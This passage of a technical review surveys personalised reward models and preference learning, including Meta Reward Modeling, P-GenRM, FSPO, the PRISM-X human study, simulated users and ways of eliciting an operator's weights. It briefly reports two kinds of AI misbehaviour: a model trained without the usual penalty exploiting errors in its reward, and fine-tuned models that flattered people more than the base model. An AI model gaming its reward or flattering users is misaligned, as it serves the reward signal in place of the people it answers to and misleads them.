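On PRISM, none of the four competing methods beat the single model, which ignores who is choosing. SynthesizeMe, which has a language model write a description of each person, scored highest of the four, at 64.5%. On Reddit TLDR, where each person supplied more choices, LoRe and GPO did slightly better than the single model.

### What a gain of one point means

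The last two rows differ only in the version of Skywork-Reward that produced the embeddings. The single model appears to have used the first version, so the fair comparison on PRISM is 64.9% against 64.2%, a gain in accuracy of 0.7 points. On Reddit TLDR the gain is 1.2 or 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues mark differences as statistically significant only for the row that uses the second version, so their tests partly measured the effect of better embeddings.

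Training on other people's choices improved accuracy far more than adapting to the individual did. It raised accuracy on PRISM from 59.5% to 64.2% before any personalisation. This suggests that most of what a reward model can easily learn from these choices is common to everyone.

Training each user's weights independently, without meta-learning, lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%. This is almost the same as LoRe's accuracy and 1.1 points lower than without personalisation. Of the 1.8 points meta-learning added, 1.1 only offset the harm of fitting weights to too little data. Without the extra emphasis on hard-to-fit users, accuracy was 64.5%.

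Another test varied the number of base functions. With only one, everybody gets the same ranking unless the weight turns negative, because changing the weight just rescales all the scores. Adding a second base function improved the results slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With two base functions, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking when both are positive, so the method describes each person's trade-off by a single number. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more choices, so that number carries some information about them.

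Whether 0.7 points is a lot depends on how much a perfect method could gain. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a recorded choice contradicts the person's settled preference, through haste or a passing mood. Let $m$ be the share of pairs on which that settled preference differs from the majority's. A perfect shared model would predict the majority's preference, and a perfect personal model the individual's:

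$$\text{shared} = (1-m)(1-\varepsilon) + m\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{personal} = 1-\varepsilon$$

The difference between them is $m(1-2\varepsilon)$. Noise therefore lowers both scores and also shrinks the benefit of knowing the person.

Two very different populations would give about the same result for a shared model:

| | People mostly agree but choose erratically | People disagree but choose consistently |
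|---|---|---|
| Choices that contradict the person's own preference ($\varepsilon$) | 30% | 5% |
| Pairs on which the person differs from the majority ($m$) | 10% | 32% |
| Perfect shared model | 66% | 66% |
| Perfect personal model | 70% | 95% |

A gain of 0.7 points over 64.2% covers about 12% of the distance to a perfect personal model in the first population, where little remains to learn, and about 2% in the second, where the method misses nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another. These results fit either population because the experiments don't measure how often people would repeat their own choices. Researchers could estimate $\varepsilon$ by showing participants some of the same pairs again a few weeks later.

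PRISM includes people's own ratings of how much qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety matter to them, which comes close to stating their weights. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information helps OpenAI's o3 model predict people's choices on a sample of the data. The model predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with no information about the person and 63.6% with the ratings. Adding the style of answer the person had asked for and an inferred description of the person raised this to 66.2%. Either people's choices are noisy, their stated wishes leave out much of what decides them, or o3 made poor use of the information.

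A method can also fail for some people even when its average accuracy is good. In Meta Reward Modeling's results for new PRISM users, the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Bad luck accounts for some of this shortfall, because the group is defined by its low test scores. If the method predicted everyone's choices equally well, at 65%, and each person had ten test comparisons (about three per dialogue), the lowest-scoring tenth would average 37%, the lowest fifth 44% and the lowest half 53%. The reported figures are 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%. Chance alone could therefore produce the whole pattern if each person had about ten comparisons, but if each had many more, the low scores would reflect people whom the method misjudges.

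On Reddit TLDR, each annotator had nearly 1,900 test pairs, so chance should have little effect on each person's result. The method still predicted the worst-served users' choices much less accurately than average, although Cai and colleagues mention below-chance results only for PRISM. Some people's choices are therefore harder to predict, but the PRISM figure probably exaggerates how badly the method serves them.

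### A reward model that writes its own criteria

P-GenRM uses a language model as the reward model. It reads three of a person's earlier choices, writes a description of what the person probably wants in the present situation, and turns the description into weighted criteria. It then scores the responses by those criteria. The weights can change with the subject. In one example, the model gave creativity 10 points out of 100 when a user asked for music, but none when the same user asked about moral responsibility, where it gave philosophical engagement 15.

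P-GenRM is trained in three stages, without MAML. The model first learns from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct predictions and for criteria that match what the person had stated. The final stage uses harder cases. Reinforcement learning was essential, since accuracy on PRISM was only 57.1% with the worked examples alone.

Zhang and colleagues used a version of PRISM with 720 users, filtered to keep data suited to testing personalisation. P-GenRM correctly predicted 65.3% of the choices, compared with 63.3% for a single model trained on all users. Averaging 16 scoring schemes for the person with eight based on similar users raised its accuracy to 68.1%. Part of that increase may come from smoothing out the language model's randomness, since 16 schemes for the person without similar users already gave 66.7%. Eight schemes from similar users alone gave only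 57.7%, so similar users' preferences were a poor substitute for the person's own.

The gains are larger than Meta Reward Modeling's, but the two studies used different selections of people and different models, so they don't show which method is better. GPO and VPL matched the single model in Cai and colleagues' tests but fell 5 to 6 points behind it here. A likely reason is that Cai and colleagues gave them embeddings from a good reward model. The choice of embeddings may change results by several times the 0.7 points at issue.

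### When a few answers are worse than none

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of earlier choices, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous language models. P-GenRM predicted 59.8% of a person's other choices correctly with one earlier choice and 64.6% with two, both below the single model's 67.2%. Accuracy rose to 72.7% with three choices and stayed about there with four. The averages are uncertain by 2 or 3 points because the data cover only 131 users, but the 7.4-point shortfall with one choice exceeds that uncertainty.

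Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, found a similar pattern in a different task, predicting how a person will answer survey questions. Their method first trains a language model on everyone's answers, then learns a small correction to the model's parameters for each person. The correction starts at zero, so a person with no answers gets the shared model.

| Share of the person's training answers | Gender and leadership | Trust in science |
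|---|---|---|
| None (shared model) | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 79.4% |

Ten percent amounts to about two to four answers. Fitting the correction to so few answers made predictions worse than using the shared model without it, and with twice as many answers the two performed about equally. Both versions received a short profile of the person, so even the shared model had some individual information. The correction is small compared with a language model of seven billion parameters, but it still contains around three million numbers per person, far more than a few answers can determine.

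Starting from the shared model doesn't prevent this harm, because the program keeps training until the correction fits the answers, including whatever is accidental in them. Meta Reward Modeling limits the harm by changing only two weights in a single training step. Its meta-training also discourages starting points that lead to overfitting. Li and colleagues did not meta-learn the starting point of the correction, so their results don't show whether that would have helped.

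### A test with known answers

Nobody knows how predictable the people in PRISM are, so the highest accuracy a model could reach on it is unknown. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer upper limit. Its 2,830 questions come from a collection that lists what each asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that avoided them. The test counts the first as correct, so it contains no recorded choices and no mistakes askers might make in choosing.

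Human annotators rated the responses out of 5. Responses that met the asker's criteria averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on those criteria, and the others averaged about 1.5. The gap was smaller for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, where responses that met the criteria averaged at least 4.9 and the others averaged 4.3 to 4.7. A reward model can therefore choose correctly in some cases just by preferring the more accurate, relevant and helpful response.

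Without any information about the asker, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 72% to 76% in the three subject areas. When it received the asker's profile and the correct criteria, it reached 97.8% to 99.1%. Ma and colleagues call this version an oracle, and they attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that the models fail to infer.

The gap shows the value of knowing what a person wants. It is weaker evidence about learning from a person's past, because the models that scored up to 76% were given no history. When Ma and colleagues added the asker's earlier questions to the input, accuracy generally fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into likely criteria. The oracle also had an easy task. The same model had written the responses to satisfy or avoid the criteria the oracle received, so its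 near-perfect score does not show how predictable real people's choices are.

The ranking of methods was also unstable in Ma and colleagues' results. On questions about lifestyle, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and no user profile, VPL scored 67% and the single model 58%. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the single model scored 71% and VPL 57%. A researcher who tested only one of these Llama models would therefore have chosen a different method depending on which one it was.

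### Predicting choices and serving people

Recorded choices can test whether a reward model predicts which of several existing responses a person preferred. An assistant trained with that reward model will write new responses, and the people in the dataset are no longer available to judge them. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers usually have a language model judge instead, and that such judges tend to favour the majority's taste. Cai and colleagues didn't train an assistant with their personal reward models, and they acknowledge that prediction accuracy may not capture whether users are satisfied. A direct test needs live users, and some of the studies that used simulated training data have included them.

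Accuracy also ignores how much each choice mattered. PRISM participants scored responses on a scale from 1 to 100. A pair scored 51 and 50 counts as much as one scored 95 and 5, unless researchers remove close pairs, as in the version Zhang and colleagues used. An extra point of accuracy could come entirely from pairs where the person would have been content with either response.

Ma and colleagues tested whether accurate reward models lead to better answers. They used each of six general reward models in two ways. In one, a small language model wrote 16 responses to every question and the reward model picked the best. In the other, the small model learned from the reward model by reinforcement learning. Another language model then judged the answers by the asker's criteria, and its judgements matched human annotators' on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs.

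Accuracy on PRISM barely predicted the results. The correlation between the two rankings (1 would mean the same order) was 0.09 when the reward model picked responses and 0.14 after reinforcement learning. The correlations for Ma and colleagues' own benchmark were higher, at 0.26 and 0.37. But with only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the test doesn't establish that either benchmark predicts the quality of answers.

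The least accurate of the six reward models, a version of InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters, got only 49% to 59% of the benchmark's pairs right but led to the second-best answers in both tests. The version with 20 billion parameters got 63% to 67% right and led to the worst. Reinforcement learning with the larger version lowered the average score of the small model being trained from 0.14 to 0.08, so its answers suited the askers less than before. Ma and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Without that penalty, a model can more easily exploit errors in its reward.

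Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train a language model with personal rewards. Three other language models, not the users themselves, rated how well its responses suited each user on a scale from 1 to 5. The training raised the average rating of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 2.95 to between 3.32 and 3.35, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training got 3.16. The experiment did not include a model trained with a single shared reward, so the improvement could have come from better responses in general as well as from a better fit to each person.

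## Language models trained on simulated people

Participants in PRISM held only about six conversations each, which leaves a meta-learning program little to train on. To get more data, Singh and colleagues used language models to simulate both the people and their choices. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), trains a language model on more than a million of these simulated choices. They first published it in 2025 and presented an extended version at the ICLR conference in 2026. Both versions include a test with real people.

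### Learning to use a person's choices

FSPO keeps the model's parameters fixed when a new user arrives. The user picks the better response in a few pairs, usually four or eight, and the program puts those pairs and choices into the model's input ahead of the user's next question. The model has practised using such input during meta-training, where each step has four parts:

1. The program picks a simulated user.
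2. It draws a few of that user's choices as examples, $S$.
3. It draws one more choice by the same user, consisting of a question $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.
4. It updates the model so that, with $S$ in the input, the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly.

The examples correspond to MAML's support set and the extra choice to its held-out set, but there is no inner training step.

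FSPO has no separate reward model either. Singh and colleagues compare the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the model gives to a response with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from a frozen earlier copy. A response that has become more likely counts as having a higher reward. For one choice, the preferred response's lead is

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, S)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, S)}$$

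and training brings this lead close to a fixed target, averaged over users, examples and held-out choices:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\; \mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, one of the values they tried, the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one should rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the odds rise further, the squared loss increases again, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The squared loss comes from an earlier method called IPO.

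In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. During training, it learns to prefer descriptions closer in meaning to the true one, which is available only because the user is simulated. In one example, the true description is of a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes spontaneous trips, dark humour and the idea of living in a van. From her choices, the model inferred that she values human connection, nature and personal growth above technology and possessions. This fits her liking for new experiences, but it omits the blog and the humour and adds a concern for the environment. The model then suggested that she volunteer in community gardens and nature reserves.

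### How to invent 1,500 people

The full dataset has 1.378 million examples in three areas. In one, users want reviews of films and books that are positive or negative, short or long. In another, they want explanations suited to their education. The third, called Roleplay, covers everyday advice, such as what to do at the weekend, for 1,500 simulated users. Its data come from a longer process:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of people from combinations of age, gender and region, with 30 people per combination.
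2. GPT-4o writes questions that anyone might ask and others that suit people with a particular trait, such as questions about retirement.
3. For each question, a model lists several viewpoints, and various models write a response from each one. For learning to cook, one viewpoint might be to watch videos and another to take a class.
4. A model tries to predict which of two responses the described person would prefer. If the description doesn't settle it, the model picks one at random and adds a sentence to the description that would justify the choice.
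5. A model labels all of the person's pairs again using the finished description. It sees each pair in both orders, and the program discards the pair if the answer changes.

Listing viewpoints makes the responses more varied, which matters because a user's choice between two nearly identical responses would reveal almost nothing about the user. Singh and colleagues borrowed the aim of variety from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many randomised simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation. When they asked one small model for several responses to the same question, the responses had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means the same meaning. Listing viewpoints and using a mix of models lowered the average to 0.71.

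The simulated users also have to be consistent, because examples are useful only if they help predict the user's other choices. Suppose a description doesn't mention diet, and the labelling model chooses vegan cakes for that person in one pair and a steakhouse in another. A model trained on many such users would learn to ignore the examples. In a test of consistency, GPT-4o labelled each pair ten times. The average entropy of its labels, a measure of how unpredictable they were, was 0.64 nats with the original descriptions and 0.13 with the completed ones (the maximum for two options is 0.69). At these values, two labels for the same pair would agree about 55% of the time with the original descriptions and more than 90% of the time with the completed ones.

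Users must also have something in common, or training on one would not help with the next. Singh and colleagues therefore measured how often users disagreed with one another and generated new data when the rate was too high.

### Results with simulated users

The Roleplay test of FSPO used new users and questions. GPT-4o was given each user's true description and judged whether FSPO's answer or the base model's suited that user better. The base model was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, from which FSPO's training started.

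| Model | Information about the user | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples in its input | Choices | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate preferred responses | Choices | 62.8% |
| VPL | Choices | 67.3% |
| IPO | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Choices | 90.3% |
| Base model | True description | 90.9% |

With a written description of the user, FSPO came almost level with a base model that received the true description. The IPO result matters just as much for judging personalisation, because that model learned from the simulated users' preferences without seeing who had made each choice and still won 72.4% of comparisons. More than two-thirds of FSPO's improvement over 50% was therefore possible without any information about the user. If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, FSPO would beat the IPO model in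 about 64% of direct comparisons, and the version with descriptions would beat it in about 78%.

The advantage also depends on having enough examples. FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons with one example, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, all below the unpersonalised model's rate, though not always by much. It reached 82.6% only with eight examples. When trained on a quarter of the preferences per user, it won 69.5% even with the full set of examples, so a developer with less data might do better training one model for everybody.

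GPT-4o also helped create the simulated users, so a high score may partly reflect how well FSPO learned GPT-4o's predictions of what a person of a certain description would like. Testing with real people provides a check on this.

### What the human study compared

In the first version of the study, 25 people recruited online each chose between two responses to each question in an opening set. FSPO used these choices as examples, and each person then compared FSPO's answers to 11 new questions with another model's. FSPO won 71.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model that Singh and colleagues had fine-tuned on varied responses from their dataset.

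The ICLR version reports results for 50 people, who each gave nine opening answers. FSPO's win rate was slightly lower against the base model, at 68.2%, and was again 72.3% against the fine-tuned model. Singh and colleagues matched the length, format and number of viewpoints of the answers, so participants didn't prefer FSPO merely because it wrote more. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation, given several hundred comparisons.

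Neither version tested the unpersonalised IPO model on people. Unlike the two models it was compared with in the human study, FSPO has learned which responses simulated users prefer and also sees the participant's own choices, so the study can't show how much of its advantage comes from personalisation. If the IPO model would have won 60% of comparisons with the base model, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer FSPO to it 59% of the time. If the IPO model had matched its 72.4% from the automatic test, the prediction would be only 45%, meaning that personalisation had made the answers worse. The study does show that training on simulated people can produce answers that real people like better.

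Adding the IPO model would answer the question. A control that takes less work would be to run FSPO twice, once with the participant's own choices and once with a stranger's. The same trained model would produce both sets of answers, so any difference in preference would have to come from the choices.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on real people's recorded choices. On PRISM, FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for IPO. This 21-point gap is far larger than any gain from personalisation in the previous section, where Meta Reward Modeling gained 0.7 points on the same dataset. The short description of the test doesn't explain how they divided each person's choices into examples and test questions. PRISM participants often rated four responses to one prompt, which makes six pairs. If some of those pairs were in each group, the model could work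 out part of the ranking without learning anything general about the person. The result is weak evidence for so large an effect until somebody repeats the test with examples and test questions from separate conversations.

### A direct comparison with 530 people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that FSPO's human study lacked, though with a different method. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, accepted an invitation to return. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with eight billion parameters. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together, and the third on the same ratings with a record of who gave each one. The fourth was given a description of the participant in its instructions.

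The personalised model learned a set of weights for each participant, used them to mix a shared group of vectors, and put the mixture at the start of its input. It had already been trained, without meta-learning, on each participant's own ratings, about 45 per person on average. Its task was therefore easier than FSPO's, because it didn't have to adapt from a handful of answers.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Average rating compared with standard Llama (0–100 scale) |
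|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came without personalisation. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after Kirk and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Among participants who chose one of the two fine-tuned models, 53% chose the personalised one. Old data probably don't explain the small gain, because 92% of participants said that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied. (Both fine-tuned models also flattered people more than standard Llama did.)

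The low score for descriptions in Kirk and colleagues' study is only weak evidence against FSPO's written descriptions. The model given descriptions in that study hadn't been trained to use them, and its answers were shorter than the other models'. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues no longer found it significantly less likely to be people's first choice.

These results make it harder to attribute most of FSPO's 68% win rate to personalisation. They don't rule out that explanation, because FSPO's participants asked for everyday recommendations, while three of the four conversation topics in PRISM-X were values, controversies and emotional wellbeing. People's tastes in holidays may vary more, or be easier to learn, than their tastes in how a model discusses politics.

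### Users made of ten reward models

PersonalLLM, a benchmark for personalisation, simulates each user as a weighted sum of ten reward models. The user always prefers the response with the higher total, so one set of weights explains all of that user's choices, as in the error-free examples with the delivery robot.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, used five such users to test reward models that combine 20 small scoring functions, called experts. A network called a router reads the prompt and sets a weight for each expert. To adapt to a user, the program keeps the experts fixed and changes only the router, using 50 of the user's choices.

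Changing the weights has little effect if all the experts rank responses the same way. Wang and colleagues' sparse design therefore adds three terms to the training loss. These terms push the router toward using few experts for each prompt, using all the experts about equally over many prompts, and avoiding experts whose scores rise and fall together. On another dataset, the average correlation between experts was 0.59 in an ordinary mixture and 0.01 in the sparse design.

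| Reward model | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after 50 examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | 91.6% | 94.1% | +2.5 |
| ArmoRM, experts trained on named qualities | 69.2% | 70.4% | +1.2 |
| HyRe, 20 reward models with adjustable weights | 93.5% | 93.7% | +0.2 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 93.5% | 92.7% | −0.7 |
| MiCRo, a mixture that spreads weight evenly | 93.5% | 92.6% | −0.9 |

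Two designs got worse after 50 answers that contained no mistakes, so the losses must come from how the models combined and adjusted their experts. The sparse design gained the most, but it started about two points lower than the ordinary one. It finished only 0.6 points above the best model's score before adaptation, which is too small a lead to be convincing with five users.

A single reward model without personalisation already predicted 92.4% of choices, which left little room to improve. Wang and colleagues paired the response that the user's weights ranked highest with the one they ranked lowest, and people with quite different priorities can often agree on which of two such responses is better.

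In another of their tests, the correct choice depended on a single quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, and could reverse when the quality changed. The sparse design's score rose from 46.3% to 72.1% with 50 examples, and by about 14 points with only five. How much personalisation helps in a simulation depends heavily on how much the designers make the users disagree.

### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

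PersonalLLM's simulated users never contradict themselves, and FSPO's would repeat a choice more than 90% of the time. Real people are less consistent. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues measured consistency by comparing participants' ratings of four conversations with their rankings of the same four. The ratings and rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of cases. Excluding ties, they agreed on just under 80% of pairs, even though participants gave both in the same session. Close calls probably explain part of the difference between 80% and 90%, because some of the conversations were likely about equally good and FSPO's data leave out many such pairs. Still, a model trained only on consistent users may trust a real person's first few choices too much.

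Kirk and colleagues also measured how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, values and stated wishes, and ranked the four models on that person's behalf. It picked the same favourite as the person 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaged over everyone, its rankings still matched people's closely. On the closest comparison, however, the simulation that read real conversations differed from the participants by ranking the model trained on everyone's ratings above the personalised one.

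Other attempts to imitate individuals have had similar results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between real people's answers and those of models built to represent them, barely better than a language model given no personal information. The same paper cites a more successful study, based on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, whose simulations were 85% as accurate at predicting people's survey answers as the people were at repeating them. A long interview seems to capture much more than a short profile, but the study's data aren't public, so other researchers can't check the result. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality scores and found that most stayed close to the population average. Such predictions can have a low average error while missing what is distinctive about each person.

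Language models can also stereotype the people they simulate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models people's demographic details and compared the models' survey answers with those people's real answers. In the United States, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. None of the models predicted individual answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographic details usually say. On questions about values in 63 countries, all of them did at least 11 percentage points worse than the table. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

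Simulated people can differ too much between groups and too little within them. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some simulated respondents ranked different kinds of privacy concern correctly but answered too uniformly. If everyone in a group gives nearly the same answer, group membership explains more of the remaining variation, so this uniformity alone can make stereotypes look stronger.

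Singh and colleagues argue that their simulated users are less exposed to stereotypes. When a description doesn't settle a choice, the program picks a response at random, so a user can acquire tastes that a language model wouldn't associate with their age, gender or region. The results of Chen and colleagues also cover only short demographic prompts, which resemble FSPO's starting descriptions more than its finished ones. But the finished descriptions still include the starting ones. One printed example is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals and often wears traditional dress. Real tastes also tend to go together, as when someone who dislikes crowds avoids both nightclubs and busy beaches, and a model can't learn such connections from tastes that the program picked independently at random.

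These faults matter more for testing than for training. FSPO doesn't need a simulated copy of any particular user, as long as practice on many invented people teaches it to use a new person's choices. Its success with 50 participants suggests that at least some of what it learned carries over to real people. The faults have more effect on the 82.6% and 90.3% win rates, because those rates measure how well the answers suited users invented by language models, as scored by a judge that had helped invent them.

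## What the operator has to supply

A real operator soon loses patience with answering questions, whereas a language model can answer a million on behalf of simulated users. Most of the methods described so far ask the operator to choose between two options. The operator could also state the weights directly, rate individual runs, demonstrate a run, describe the desired trade-off in writing, or let the system use records of past decisions.

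### Stating the weights

An operator can state the weights in a few seconds, and if they are accurate, the system needs nothing else. Psychologists have tested how accurately people report their own weights by comparing the reported weights with weights fitted to each person's choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would know substantially less about their own weights.

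*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing schools, found a weaker match. For each of seven attributes, it compared how important parents said the attribute was with how much it influenced their choices. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and averaged 0.39. They aren't directly comparable with the first study's, which compare the attributes within one person. Scoring the schools with the parents' stated weights would still have led to the same choice in 84% of 2,828 cases. Many decisions aren't close, so moderately wrong weights often don't change the choice. For example, the delivery robot chooses run D for any stated speed weight between 0.5 and 0.6.

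A high correlation can also hide a serious error. Suppose an operator's true weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, but the operator states 0.24, 0.28 and 0.48. The correlation is exactly 1 because the stated weights have the right order and relative spacing, even though the operator has given the third objective a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.7.

The units also cause trouble, because the operator has probably never seen the scale the engineers use to score speed. It may be safer to ask how many minutes of delay a given saving in battery charge is worth. Even a correct answer can go out of date if priorities shift during the day.

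### Comparisons and how to choose them

A comparison is easier, and in the robot studies an answer took seven to nine seconds. But each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the choice of which pair to show matters a lot. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule for this choice called volume removal. The program keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. After an answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that an operator with those weights would have given that answer. This reduces the total, and the program chooses the pair that should reduce it most.

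To calculate this, the program draws $M$ sets of weights from its current probabilities. For each set $m$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance $p_m$ that such an operator would pick the first run. If $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, the expected reduction is

$$2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

This is largest when $\bar p$ is 0.5, where the program cannot predict the answer at all. In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues' method found the intended reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new manoeuvres to ask about.

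Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, pointed out a flaw in this rule. If the program shows the same run twice, the answer is a coin toss whatever the weights are, so $\bar p$ is exactly 0.5 and the useless question gets the highest possible score. They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

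Here $H$ is the entropy defined in the section on theory. The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer. The second measures how unsure the operator would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good question has an answer that the program can't predict but the operator can easily give.

Suppose the delivery robot's program assigns equal probability to speed weights of 0.2 and 0.9. Shown runs A and B, an operator with a weight of 0.2 picks A 7% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.9 picks A 91% of the time. The average is 48.9%, so the volume removal score for this comparison is 0.4998, slightly below the 0.5 for showing run D twice. The information gain is about 0.60 bits for comparing A and B and zero for the repeated run.

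Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in studies with people. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced a question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. They had first ranked the objectives by importance to encourage consistent answers, so an operator who hasn't done this may answer less consistently.

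Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The designers assign each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. The rule counts any information about the weights as a gain, even if it wouldn't change what the robot does. If the penalties were low enough, the delivery robot would keep asking questions after the two answers that settled its choice of run D.

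### Questions for a user of a language model

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, PReF, uses base reward functions shared across users and, like LoRe, fits only the weights for a new user. A penalty on large weights keeps the user's first few answers from having too much influence. PReF has no meta-learned starting point, so it treats all responses as equally good until the user gives a first answer.

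Let $d$ be the list of differences between two responses on the base functions. The program looks for the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged, $p_s$ is the predicted probability of one of the two answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (This $H$ is a matrix, not the entropy.) The matrix records how much the earlier questions have revealed about each base function.

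Suppose a user has judged four pairs that differed by one point in formality and not at all in length, and each was predicted to be a tie. With $\beta = 0.1$, the entries of $H$ are 1.1 for formality and 0.1 for length. A new pair that differs by one point scores 0.95 if the difference is in formality and 3.16 if it is in length, so the program should ask about length next. To get such a pair, it has the language model write two responses that lie as far as possible in opposite directions, instead of searching a list. This avoids the problem of the delivery robot's clearance weight, which could not be learned from any available pair of runs, as long as one of the base functions measures the missing quality.

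In a test with 28 volunteers, each person made 15 choices that PReF learned from and then 15 more for evaluation, without being told which were which. They preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Like FSPO's human study, the test did not include a version trained on everybody's preferences together, so some of the advantage may come from changes most people would like.

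With simulated users, 15 questions chosen by PReF worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Results were less consistent in the robot studies described earlier. Choosing questions helped Ren and colleagues mainly when the teacher also made mistakes on comparisons that weren't close, and it helped Hejna and Sadigh only on some tasks. Citing studies from other areas of machine learning, Hejna and Sadigh also argue that choosing questions is often not much more efficient in practice than asking random ones.

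The reward model may explain much of the difference. PReF estimates only a few weights, so it can calculate its uncertainty about them fairly accurately. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model is a neural network, and disagreement between copies of it gives a much cruder estimate of uncertainty, which often led to pairs that people could not tell apart. Choosing questions instead of asking random ones therefore seems most worthwhile when the objectives are already known and the options look clearly different. PReF's advantage over random questions still needs a test with people, who get tired and misread things.

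### Ratings

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, because it has more than two possible values. If the delivery operator had a speed weight of 0.58 and rated runs on exactly the robot's scale, rounded to whole points, run A would get a 5 and run C a 6. The first rating puts the weight between 0.417 and 0.583, and the second puts it between 0.5625 and 0.6875. Together they leave a range about 0.02 wide, slightly narrower than the range left by the two comparisons in the section on theory.

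But people don't share the robot's scale. If the same operator adds half a point to every score, both runs get a 6. The robot then places the weight between 0.583 and 0.6875, which excludes the true value, and using the midpoint, it chooses run C instead of D. If the operator compares the two runs instead of scoring them, the extra half point applies to both and cancels out.

Ratings are also harder for people to give than comparisons. Sadigh and colleagues note that people find it hard to say how much numerical reward an action should get. Hejna and Sadigh used comparisons for the same reason, citing George Miller's argument in his 1956 article on "the magical number seven" that people can reliably distinguish only about seven levels of a quantity. On that view, most steps on a 100-point scale add no information.

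In some datasets, people rate several qualities of a response separately. In HelpSteer2, for example, they rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. A system can learn from such ratings how to measure the objectives, but not how to balance them for one person. The same is true of the separate comparisons that Torne and colleagues collected.

### Demonstrations

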